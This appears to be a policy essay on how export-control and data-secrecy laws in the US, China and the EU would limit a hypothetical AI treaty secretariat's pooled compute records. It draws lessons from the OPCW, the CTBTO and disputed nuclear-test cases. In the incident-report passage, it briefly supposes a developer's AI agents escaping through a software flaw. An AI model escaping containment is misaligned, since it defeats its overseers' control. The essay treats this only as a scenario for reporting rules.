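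Most of Fenwold's training-run record can also be shared under these rules, because the chip count, dates, total compute and number of parameters describe what Fenwold did without explaining how to do it. Inspectors might also ask for an annex explaining how Fenwold got 40 percent of the chips' rated speed. Fenwold would probably need a licence to show the annex to a Chinese official if it describes a custom chip or the internal design of a controlled server. It probably wouldn't need one if the annex describes only the choice of training data, because an AI model is not itself on the control list.

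So the law protects Fenwold's most valuable commercial secrets rather badly, and a developer shouldn't assume a field is safe to share just because sharing it doesn't require a licence.

An incident report that describes a software flaw could contain controlled technology if it explains how to build an attack. But Akin Gump's *U.S. Department of Commerce Implements New Export Controls* explains that the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) exempts technology for developing intrusion software from the usual control-list entry if the sender shares it for "vulnerability disclosure" or "cyber incident response". Such technology falls into a residual category instead, which needs no licence for most destinations.

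The exemption depends on who receives the report. Vulnerability disclosure means reporting a flaw to, or analysing it with, people or organisations responsible for fixing it or coordinating the fix. The affected supplier clearly qualifies, and so would a secretariat team that coordinates repairs, but an intelligence officer in Country Q with no role in the fix would not.

Governments had to negotiate for this exemption. Security companies feared that an earlier international agreement on hacking tools would stop them from warning one another. According to the rule on govinfo, the United States went back to its partners in 2016 and 2017 and obtained the exemption in December 2017. BIS added it to American rules four years later. Members of an AI treaty could seek a similar exemption, but they shouldn't expect to get it quickly.

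### Could the secretariat's staff read the files?

If American technology reached a secretariat in Vienna, sending it on to Beijing would be a "reexport" that might need its own licence. Showing it to a Chinese analyst in the Vienna office could also count as a reexport.

Under Bureau of Industry and Security rules, an organisation that is allowed to have the technology can usually show it to permanent employees who are citizens only of certain close American allies. For other employees, it can rely on a security clearance from the host government or screen them for "substantive contacts" with countries under an arms embargo. Such contacts include regular travel to those countries, a home or business relationships there, and "continued demonstrated allegiance" to them.

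An analyst who came from a Chinese laboratory and planned to return there would almost certainly have such contacts. The rules then presume a risk of diversion unless BIS decides otherwise. This presumption would make it hard for a store to have an American and a Chinese analyst open technical files together, as it might want.

The screening option also requires the organisation to keep its screening records for at least five years and give them to BIS investigators on request. An international body whose archives are immune from searches would probably refuse such requests. Keeping controlled technology out of the files avoids these problems, which is a strong reason to do so.

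BIS also restricts what Americans may do, anywhere in the world, to support certain foreign military-intelligence agencies, and this rule could apply even to sharing a bare chip count. In many countries, the officials best able to check a rival's AI records would work for an intelligence service. An American on the secretariat's staff would want written assurance that sending them the quarterly figures was legal.

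### The rules on model weights and chips

A pooled data store wouldn't hold model weights, but inspectors testing a model might need access to them. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, would have controlled the weights of the most advanced models. It applied to closed-weight models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, according to Faegre Drinker (2025). GAO reports that most companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply. That month, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule.

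BIS formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule on 19 November 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) confirms that this removed the entry for model weights from the control list. Restrictions on particular users can still apply to weights, and controls on advanced chips remain, including a licence requirement for China.

The rule that rescinded the old one also added new restrictions. American controls had stopped Chinese companies from buying the best chips, but not from renting them abroad. BIS had decided in 2009 that providing cloud computing capacity was not an export, and confirmed this in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

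Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), exporters need a licence for chips if they know that a data centre will use them to supply a significant volume of compute to companies headquartered in China or another embargoed country. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. If Fenwold's chips reach 10¹⁵ FLOP per second in 16-bit arithmetic, each one counts as 16,000 units, and the threshold is 750 chips. Fenwold's 12,000 chips would be 16 times that number.

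Data centres that already supply such companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Systems that recommend products or posts are exempt.

None of this restricts monitoring data as such. The new control covers chips, servers, and related software and technology when they are destined for these data centres. A report that a Chinese company rents 2,000 chips in Malaysia is not itself a chip and does not explain how to build one. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) states that the purpose is to prevent companies from using data centres in third countries to get around existing restrictions.

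The rule could still make it harder to collect complete records for the store. If the Malaysian data centre has no licence, American investigators could use its capacity record as evidence. The data centre and its largest customer would therefore both have good reason to keep that customer out of the record. A treaty could forbid members to use the records for export enforcement, but American officials would find it difficult to ignore what they had read.

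The rule also affects what some members could see. Exporting chip technology to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil or Thailand now requires a licence, unless the recipient is a company headquartered in the United States. A Brazilian official might therefore have to wait for the US government's permission to read a technical annex, even though Brazil is not the rival it is worried about.

### What China's laws would allow

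China controls the export of information in much the same way. Its Export Control Law of 2020 covers technical data about controlled items, and it also applies when Chinese citizens or organisations supply the items or the data to foreigners. A separate catalogue lists technologies that companies may not export at all or may export only with a licence. In 2020, while the United States was pressing for the sale of the video app TikTok, the Chinese government added technology for personalised recommendations to the technologies that need a licence.

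On 16 October 2026 China proposed controls on 23 more AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. The draft covers deploying restricted models overseas but not using them through a website, an app or a programming interface, according to *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (AsiaOne, 2026). Technology already public through papers or open-source releases is exempt. The commerce ministry said most AI technology would remain freely exportable. Until a final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (ChinaTalk, 2026).

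A Chinese chip count would probably pass these rules as easily as an American one would pass BIS's rules. A technical annex about how a Chinese developer links thousands of domestic chips into one cluster might not pass, and the US government would protect similar knowledge from China.

Unlike export controls, China's data laws apply whether or not the information counts as technology. The Data Security Law of 2021 has a category of "important data", which companies can send abroad only after passing a government security assessment. Companies can generally assume that their data is outside the category unless the authorities have notified them or published a list that includes it. Data about large AI data centres would be an obvious addition to such a list.

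The assessment can take about eleven weeks, with limits of 5 working days for a first check, 7 to accept the application and 45 to decide. Officials can extend the last limit. An approval lasts three years, so the assessment would delay a developer's first quarterly report much more than later ones. The same law forbids anyone to give data stored in China to a foreign judicial or law enforcement body without approval. It is unclear whether a treaty secretariat that investigates violations would count as such a body.

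China's state secrets law could apply even to a national total. The version in force since May 2024 requires agencies to tighten their handling of data that becomes secret when combined, so a hundred site records that are harmless individually could be secret together. American rules on classified information include a similar principle, so neither government could promise that a total is always safer to release than its parts.

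The most direct conflict is over incident reports. Chinese rules from 2021 forbid giving details of an undisclosed flaw in a network product to any foreign organisation or person except the product's supplier. If a Chinese developer discovered that its AI agents had escaped through a flaw in an American company's software, it could tell that company but not the secretariat, which would want to warn everyone else. The rules also require suppliers to report flaws in their products to China's industry ministry within 48 hours. Other governments would be reluctant to send warnings to a system in which China receives reports early but can't send any.

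| Record | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| National compute total | No export licence | Could be a state secret |
| Chip inventory by site | No licence for counts and locations, possibly one for network designs | Security assessment if the authorities treat it as important data |
| Training-run record with technical detail | No licence for compute and dates, probably one for chip designs | Possible export licence for the technical detail, plus the data rules |
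| Incident report describing a flaw | Exemption if it goes to those fixing the flaw | Only the supplier may receive it abroad before disclosure |

The EU's dual-use regulation of 2021 is closer to the American model. It controls technology needed to develop, produce or use a listed item, and exempts information in the public domain. Making technology available electronically to someone outside the EU counts as an export, and national authorities issue the licences. Most listed technology can move freely within the EU. A French developer could therefore send a technical file to a secretariat in Vienna without a licence, but the secretariat might need one before an official in Beijing could download it.

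### What the nuclear and chemical inspectors got

Governments have made exceptions to export controls for inspectorates before. The American exception, in eCFR's *Governments, international organizations, international inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, lets companies send goods and software to the IAEA for its safeguards work. The agency can take them to any country if it keeps control of them and returns them to one of its offices when it no longer needs them. An American camera could therefore go to a nuclear plant almost anywhere. But the exception doesn't mention technology, so it would do little for a body that mainly handles records.

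The exception for the OPCW is much broader. It covers controlled technology relating to an inspection site, including whatever foreign inspectors learn by looking at American equipment or talking to staff. The OPCW must keep "effective control" of the equipment it receives and the technology for running it, and the exception depends on strict protection of business information. A similar provision would let a Chinese inspector walk through Eastmoor and see what was on the screens without breaching export controls.

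It isn't clear whether the OPCW could then show that technology to China's government. The exception allows the OPCW to reexport for "official international inspection and verification use", which might include a report to members, but it has no explicit rule on releasing information to them. A separate regulation, reproduced by CustomsMobile, provides for the American government to disclose confidential business information to the OPCW. The 1998 law behind it also provides for disclosure to other states in the convention, under the convention's confidentiality rules. **An AI treaty would need both kinds of permission in writing, one for the secretariat and one for its members.**

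Without a new exception, the best route would be through the American government. eCFR also allows a federal agency to export items to carry out a lawful programme with an international organisation. Fenwold could file its record with the Department of Commerce, which would send it to the secretariat. But the department couldn't simply forward the record on Fenwold's behalf, and it isn't clear that the permission would cover what the secretariat did with it next. A broader exception for friendly governments excludes bodies such as the United Nations, because some of their members aren't on the list of cooperating governments.

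### Do the controls block a useful store?

Developers' lawyers have good reason to be cautious, because deliberately breaking American export rules can bring up to twenty years in prison and a fine of $1 million. A lawyer who isn't sure whether a utilisation figure counts as technology under those rules will tell Fenwold to leave it out. If each developer and government leaves out different fields, the records won't be comparable.

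Checking the records would raise more export-control problems than sharing them. Shavit's scheme for detecting hidden training runs needs trusted software on the chips, and both sides would have to inspect that software closely enough to confirm that it works as claimed. The inspection would show a rival's engineers how the most tightly controlled chips work. If the United States and China can't license that disclosure, they will have to rely on cruder evidence such as chip counts, electricity use and site visits.

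Still, I think the case for keeping the controls is stronger for the data store itself. A member state needs to know how much compute a developer used, not how to build the chips. Officials under pressure to be transparent might give away too much, and under export rules they must ask whether a technical annex is necessary. The controls would be a poor reason to withhold a compute total or a finding of compliance, since those contain no technology.

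One way for members to deal with the remaining legal obstacles would be to release only totals. This would avoid nearly all the American licensing problems, but not China's secrecy law, and rivals could not check individual runs.

A general licence would approve certain fields for a named secretariat in advance. BIS could issue or withdraw one quickly. It abandoned the AI Diffusion Rule after four months, and China would hesitate to hand over its own records in return for a licence that could be withdrawn so easily. A treaty exception backed by national legislation would be much harder to reverse, but it would take longer because an American treaty needs the approval of two-thirds of the Senate.

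The most practical arrangement would probably be for American and Chinese export officials to first review the blank form field by field, removing or rewording anything that required technical detail. China would then approve the remaining fields as a class, so that developers wouldn't need a new security assessment every quarter. The treaty exception could then cover only what inspectors see on site and urgent warnings about flaws.

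Some governments would insist on screening each completed record as well. The treaty should give them a short deadline, perhaps two weeks for a training-run record and two hours for a warning, after which the record goes out automatically. They should be allowed to remove only technical detail and required to mark each gap. Even then, Country Q could not check Country P's claim that a gap in Fenwold's record had contained a chip design.

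## Can findings be trusted when the evidence is secret?

Country Q would have the same difficulty with the secretariat's findings as with the gaps in Fenwold's record. Country P might never join the treaty without confidentiality, but because the evidence is confidential, Q is told only that P complied and has to decide whether to believe it.

Q might think the inspectors made an honest mistake, or that they were protecting P. Suppose Q initially sees a 20 percent chance that P cheated, and believes honest inspectors would catch a cheat 90 percent of the time and never accuse anyone falsely. If Q is certain the inspectors are honest, a clean report lowers its suspicion to about 2 percent. If Q thinks there is an even chance that they would clear P whatever they found, the same report lowers it only to 12 percent.

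Better instruments would hardly help in the second case. Even if honest inspectors caught every cheat, Q's suspicion would still be 11 percent after a clean report. Halving the suspected chance of bias would lower it to 7.5 percent. These numbers are invented, but they show why a technically excellent inspectorate can fail to persuade anyone.

### Evidence that everyone can analyse

The simplest way to deal with both doubts is to let Q see the evidence. After North Korea's nuclear test in February 2013, 96 stations in the test ban network detected the shock, according to CJR's *Nuclear knowledge* (2013). Every member could redo the analysis from the same readings. North Korea also announced the test, which made this an easy case.

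A more recent dispute is much harder to settle. In February 2026 the United States accused China of conducting a secret nuclear test on 22 June 2020, the first time it had directly accused China of violating the test ban (Liang, 2026, *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*). The main public evidence was a magnitude 2.75 event recorded by a station in Kazakhstan about 450 miles away. Christopher Yeaw, an American official, saw "very little possibility" that it was anything but an explosion (Brumfiel, 2026, *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test*). Yeaw said China had muffled the blast, which is done by setting it off in a large underground cavity.

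Others could check this accusation. The Norwegian monitoring organisation NORSAR found the signal and agreed that it was consistent with an explosion. But natural earthquakes can look similar when only one good station records them, so NORSAR could neither confirm nor refute it. The head of the test ban organisation reported two very small events 12 seconds apart (Floyd (2026), in *Statement by Robert Floyd, Executive Secretary of the CTBTO*). The organisation's network can identify nuclear explosions equivalent to about 500 tonnes of TNT or more, and these events were far smaller.

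Rombach (2026), in *China's Secret Nuclear Tests*, finds the two events suspicious because a cavity that collapses after a blast can cause a second shock. However, the coordinates Floyd published are almost 60 kilometres apart, much too far for a blast and the collapse of its own cavity. This doesn't refute the theory, since nobody can locate such weak events precisely, but anyone can raise the objection because the coordinates are public.

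Kitov (2026), in *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020*, went further and searched three days of the network's data for signals resembling those of earlier events in the region. The search produced 30 candidate events, 12 of them on June 22. Most of the 30 probably came from mining and other industry, and analysts would still have to review the candidates.

The shared data established the time and rough size of the event but didn't settle the dispute. The evidence that could settle it may be in the two governments' own files. Yeaw wouldn't tell Brumfiel whether the United States had further intelligence. Rombach thinks more American disclosure would help but accepts that Washington has to protect its sources. China has a large network of earthquake sensors whose data is mostly closed to outsiders, and the geophysicist Paul Richards thinks finer data from more stations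 could resolve the matter (Science's *Allegations of a Chinese nuclear blast may reignite weapons testing* (2026)). In September the Wall Street Journal reported that the two governments were holding confidential talks, according to Political Wire's *Trump Officials Press China On Suspected Nuclear Tests* (2026).

China also made use of the network's limits. Floyd first said that the stations had detected nothing consistent with a nuclear test that day, as quoted in JIIA's *Allegations of a Chinese Nuclear Test* (2026). In an interview published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2026), an ambassador cited this statement to reject the accusation. But the network could easily have missed a test that small, so the statement did little to clear China. An AI secretariat that reports no violations should always state how large a violation it could have missed.

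The case for wide openness is that nobody has to trust the inspectors. Outsiders can find the inspectors' mistakes, and a government they accuse can't simply call them biased. But with AI, the same openness would give Fenwold's records to its competitors and to possible saboteurs.

### Douma and the leaked assessment

Defenders of confidentiality can reply that inspectors learn more when they promise to keep secrets. A witness in a war zone may talk only if nobody will publish their name, and Fenwold may open its logs only to a few people. A finding that draws on this secret evidence may be more accurate than one based only on public evidence, even though few people can check it. But the argument depends on people trusting the inspectors, and the OPCW's investigation in Douma shows how quickly some people can lose that trust.

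In April 2018 the OPCW sent a team to Syria to find out whether someone had used a chemical weapon in the town of Douma, near Damascus. Its final report, in March 2019, found "reasonable grounds" to believe someone had. The chemical was probably chlorine, possibly from two gas cylinders found at the scene, according to *Leaked OPCW documents* (2019). The Syrian government and its ally Russia denied that there had been a chemical attack.

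About ten weeks later, an internal engineering assessment appeared on the website of a group of academics who doubted the finding. It was dated two days before the final report, according to OPCW's *Report of the Investigation into Possible Breaches of Confidentiality* (2020). The inspector who wrote it thought the cylinders were more likely placed by hand than dropped from an aircraft, which would mean that someone had staged the scene.

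Critics treated the document as proof of a cover-up. *How the OPCW's investigation of the Douma incident was nobbled* called for an independent re-examination of all the OPCW's earlier investigations of alleged chemical attacks in Syria. In the Courage Foundation's *Analytical Points* (2019), a panel reported that many of the Douma inspectors had no part in the final report and didn't know its contents until it was published. According to a United Nations document (2020), a former inspector said that by July 2018 the team had serious misgivings about whether a chemical attack had happened.

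The OPCW stood by its finding. Its Director-General said it encouraged serious internal debate so that it could consider all views. The OPCW also investigated the leak, interviewed 29 witnesses and concluded that two former inspectors had deliberately breached confidentiality. Arab News' *Russian denials of Syria chemical attack undermined by inquiry* reports that "Inspector A", who wrote the assessment, had not seen all the witness interviews and laboratory tests. "Inspector B" had never left the command post in Damascus, and the team did most of its work after he left the OPCW. Both men declined to take part in the inquiry.

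These facts are good reasons to give the assessment less weight, but they don't show whether its engineering was right. The inquiry was also less independent than its label on OPCW's *Douma* page, "Independent Investigation", suggests, because the organisation's own deputy head led it, assisted by two outside investigators (Melono (2020), in *Opening Remarks by the OPCW Deputy Director-General*). Syria sent the OPCW a list of formal questions and asked it to publish the answers.

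A separate OPCW team, whose job was to identify attackers, later re-examined the engineering question. In January 2023 it found reasonable grounds to believe that at least one Syrian air force helicopter had dropped the two cylinders, killing 43 people. It also investigated the claims of staging and found no concrete information to support them. Syria and Russia rejected this report too. The second investigation strongly countered the charge that the OPCW had got the engineering wrong, but it did little to counter the charge that the OPCW served Western governments, because it came from the same organisation.

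Secrecy made the dispute worse in at least one way, because the public couldn't check claims when they were first made. *Leaked OPCW documents* describes how supporters of a second insider treated his claims as established fact for weeks before anyone could read the documents behind them. WikiLeaks then published one email in November 2019 and five more documents in December. Someone who leaks from a closed file can choose what the public sees first, and the organisation can't easily release the rest in reply.

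An AI secretariat might be more exposed to this than the OPCW. If it lets each analyst read only part of the files to prevent leaks, more analysts will have incomplete knowledge. One who hasn't seen the record that explains a discrepancy could sincerely conclude that Fenwold broke the limit and leak a memo saying so.

### The stations that went quiet

Inspectors can also lose evidence before they analyse it. On 8 August 2019, an explosion at a missile test site near Nyonoksa, in northern Russia, killed at least five people. The two nearest Russian stations that sample the air for radioactive particles, Dubna and Kirov, stopped sending data to Vienna on 10 August, according to The Independent. Two more, in Siberia, stopped after 13 August. Russian officials blamed communication and network problems, but the defence ministry that carried out the missile test also ran the stations (Meduza's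 *Russian officials have openly acknowledged the country's August 8 nuclear blast* (2019)).

Arms Control Wonk's *The Odds of Simultaneous Multiple Independent Detector Failures* (2019) raised the question of whether the outages were a coincidence. If each of Russia's seven stations had a 5 percent chance of dropping out in any week, the chance of at least four doing so in the same week would be about 1 in 5,000. That assumes the failures are independent, but a fault in a shared network link could take several stations offline at once. The timing was still suspicious. A simulation that the CTBTO's head posted showed the plume reaching Dubna and Kirov on 10 and 11 August, according to Dawn's *Global network's nuclear sensors went offline after mystery blast* (2019).

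If Russia was trying to hide the explosion, it failed. Four other stations had detected an event that coincided with it (The Barents Observer's *Russia's Nuclear Monitors 'Went Silent' Following Rocket Explosion*), and the arms expert Jeffrey Lewis argued that the network was too dense for one country to conceal such an explosion. The missing readings mattered more for working out what had exploded. In its public modelling, the University of Vienna (2019) first noted signs that didn't fit a typical reactor accident, then added on 26 August that fission isotopes did point to a reactor accident.

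At least one station was transmitting again by 20 August, according to Reuters' *Some Russian Radiation Sensors Back Online After Rocket Explosion, Monitor Says* (2019). Anne Pellegrino, an analyst quoted by DW, thought the stations had probably kept recording without passing on the results.

In 2019, the public learned only on 18 August, from the CTBTO's head, that the monitoring stations at Dubna and Kirov had gone down eight days earlier. An AI treaty would be far more vulnerable to such a gap, because a training run releases nothing that another country's detectors could pick up. If Country Q stopped reporting from its data centres during a surge, other members might have only satellite photographs to go on. The secretariat should therefore publish a list of overdue reports within a day. The list would reveal nothing about the reports' contents, and it would discourage members from withholding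 them.

### Who loses most from secrecy?

The United States can combine the shared test ban data with readings from its own satellites and air-sampling aircraft. Rombach notes that national systems are often better than the CTBTO's. A country without such systems depends on what others release, and would have to trust an AI secretariat's verdict if it came without the evidence.

Access to data doesn't solve this by itself. After the Fukushima nuclear accident in 2011, 130 of the 183 members of the test ban organisation (CTBTO) were receiving its data and bulletins, according to the organisation. All 183 were entitled to them. Four years later the organisation was still encouraging scientists in developing countries to use the data (*Nuclear monitoring body urges scientists to use its data* (2015)). Small states in an AI treaty would need money and training as well as access to data.

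Independent researchers have the skills to check findings but often lack the data. *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China's Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur*, from the American think tank CSIS, found nothing conclusive either way in satellite pictures of the site. The analysts also searched several geological databases, which showed no seismic event there on the day of the alleged test, although the shared network had recorded two events nearby.

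Secrecy can physically harm the public. During the Fukushima accident, thousands of people fled north along the path of the radioactive plume. Critics told CJR that the Japanese government had withheld information that could have led those evacuees out of danger. Keeping an AI incident report secret could do similar harm if a hospital continued to use software that the secretariat knew was unsafe.

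### Should every scientist get the test ban data?

Fukushima also set off a debate about opening the network's data. The network's stations were sending detailed radiation readings to Vienna, and member states received them daily. But the CTBTO couldn't publish them because its members hadn't given it a mandate to do so for nuclear accidents (Butler, in *Radiation Data from Japanese Disaster Starts to Filter out*).

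Lars-Erik De Geer, a Swedish defence scientist who had worked at the CTBTO, thought that all of the data "should be totally open". He said certain states wanted everything classified, and that even releasing data for tsunami warnings had taken years of discussion. The German official Wolfgang Weiss argued that openness would improve the network. Some readings showed unusual ratios of xenon isotopes, and nobody knew whether the cause was reactor physics or badly calibrated equipment. Outside scientists might find the cause, which would help the network trace future weapons tests (Brumfiel 2011, *Researchers call for nuclear data release*). A National Research Council panel complained in the 1990s that closed American monitoring data was holding back research, including on nuclear monitoring.

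The Austrian official Alexander Kmentt told CJR that a suspected nuclear test requires secrecy, although he called releasing data after a nuclear disaster a "no brainer". Early readings can mislead even experts, and a mistake about a suspected weapons test could start a crisis. In the first days of the Fukushima disaster, De Geer thought the data didn't show a large meltdown, but warned that this might change. Fuel had in fact melted in three reactors. Contamination had also spoiled the first samples from a station near Tokyo.

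But secrecy only limits such mistakes to governments, which are the ones that might act on them. A better safeguard is to label early data as unreviewed, and to delay it briefly if a wrong reading would be dangerous.

Openness so far varies by state. Austria published its own analyses during the accident, and Germany and the Philippines followed. Outside researchers generally need a contract to use the data, but since 2014 anyone has been able to use the underwater sound data from stations on Australian, British and American territory, according to *The Hydroacoustic Network of the CTBT International Monitoring System* (2022). So states can open their data without waiting for others to agree. Members of an AI treaty should likewise be free to publish their own records, with the consent of any developer whose secrets are in them.

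### Open methods and closed data

As a compromise, the secretariat could publish how it reaches its findings but not the records themselves. Anyone could then read the rules for estimating Fenwold's compute from chip counts and running times, test them on invented records and point out mistakes. The strongest argument for this is that many possible errors are in the method, which contains few of Fenwold's secrets. Kitov, for example, published the search rules and thresholds along with the results, so other seismologists can criticise the method without first agreeing about China.

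Openness about methods can't show whether the inspectors entered honest figures or why they ignored a colleague's objection. Those problems would need other remedies.

| Remedy | If critics allege error | If critics allege bias |
|---|---|---|
| Published methods | Strong for mistakes of reasoning | Some help, if the secretariat fixes the method in advance |
| Review by experts from rival states | Good, if they see the full file | Strongest |
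| Reproducible calculations on protected data | Strong for mistakes of arithmetic | Some help, because nobody can alter the result |
| Reasons for each redaction | Little help | Some help |
| Dissenting opinions | Good | Good against a charge of suppression |
| Later declassification | Strong, but late | Strong, but late |

If an expert from Country Q, a rival of Country P, reads the full file and confirms that P stayed within the limit, other governments have good reason to believe it, since Q had no wish to help P. They have much less reason to believe an objection from the same expert, because Q might have ordered it. The review team therefore needs some members from countries with no stake in the dispute. States also have to accept the invitation to take part. Rombach recounts that the Biden administration invited observers from the other four recognised nuclear powers to its Nevada test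 site, and that China and Russia declined.

Attested computation would also let outside experts run approved variations of the analysis to see whether a different assumption changes the answer, but it still couldn't expose a false record.

Giving a reason for each redaction helps readers judge how much the missing material matters without revealing it. A label such as "Chip design, not used in the compute estimate" is much more reassuring than a black bar. A reviewer who has seen the original should confirm each reason, because otherwise whoever made the redaction could put that label on anything.

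Dissenting opinions might have helped most in the Douma case. The OPCW could have printed Inspector A's calculations next to an explanation of why the team rejected them. Syria and Russia would still have used the dissent, but nobody could have presented it as a discovery. Governments might press their own nationals to dissent, so each opinion should have to identify the evidence or the step in the reasoning it disputes.

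Declassifying the evidence once Fenwold's figures are out of date can answer both charges, and officials who know their file will be opened in five years may be more careful today. But a late release can't always repair the damage. More than five years passed between the alleged Chinese test and the American accusation, and PISM's *Alleged Violation of Nuclear Tests Moratorium by China* argues that the delay and the lack of on-site inspections now make the dispute hard to resolve. If the secretariat waits until after a crisis to release its evidence, the other side may already have started its own surge.
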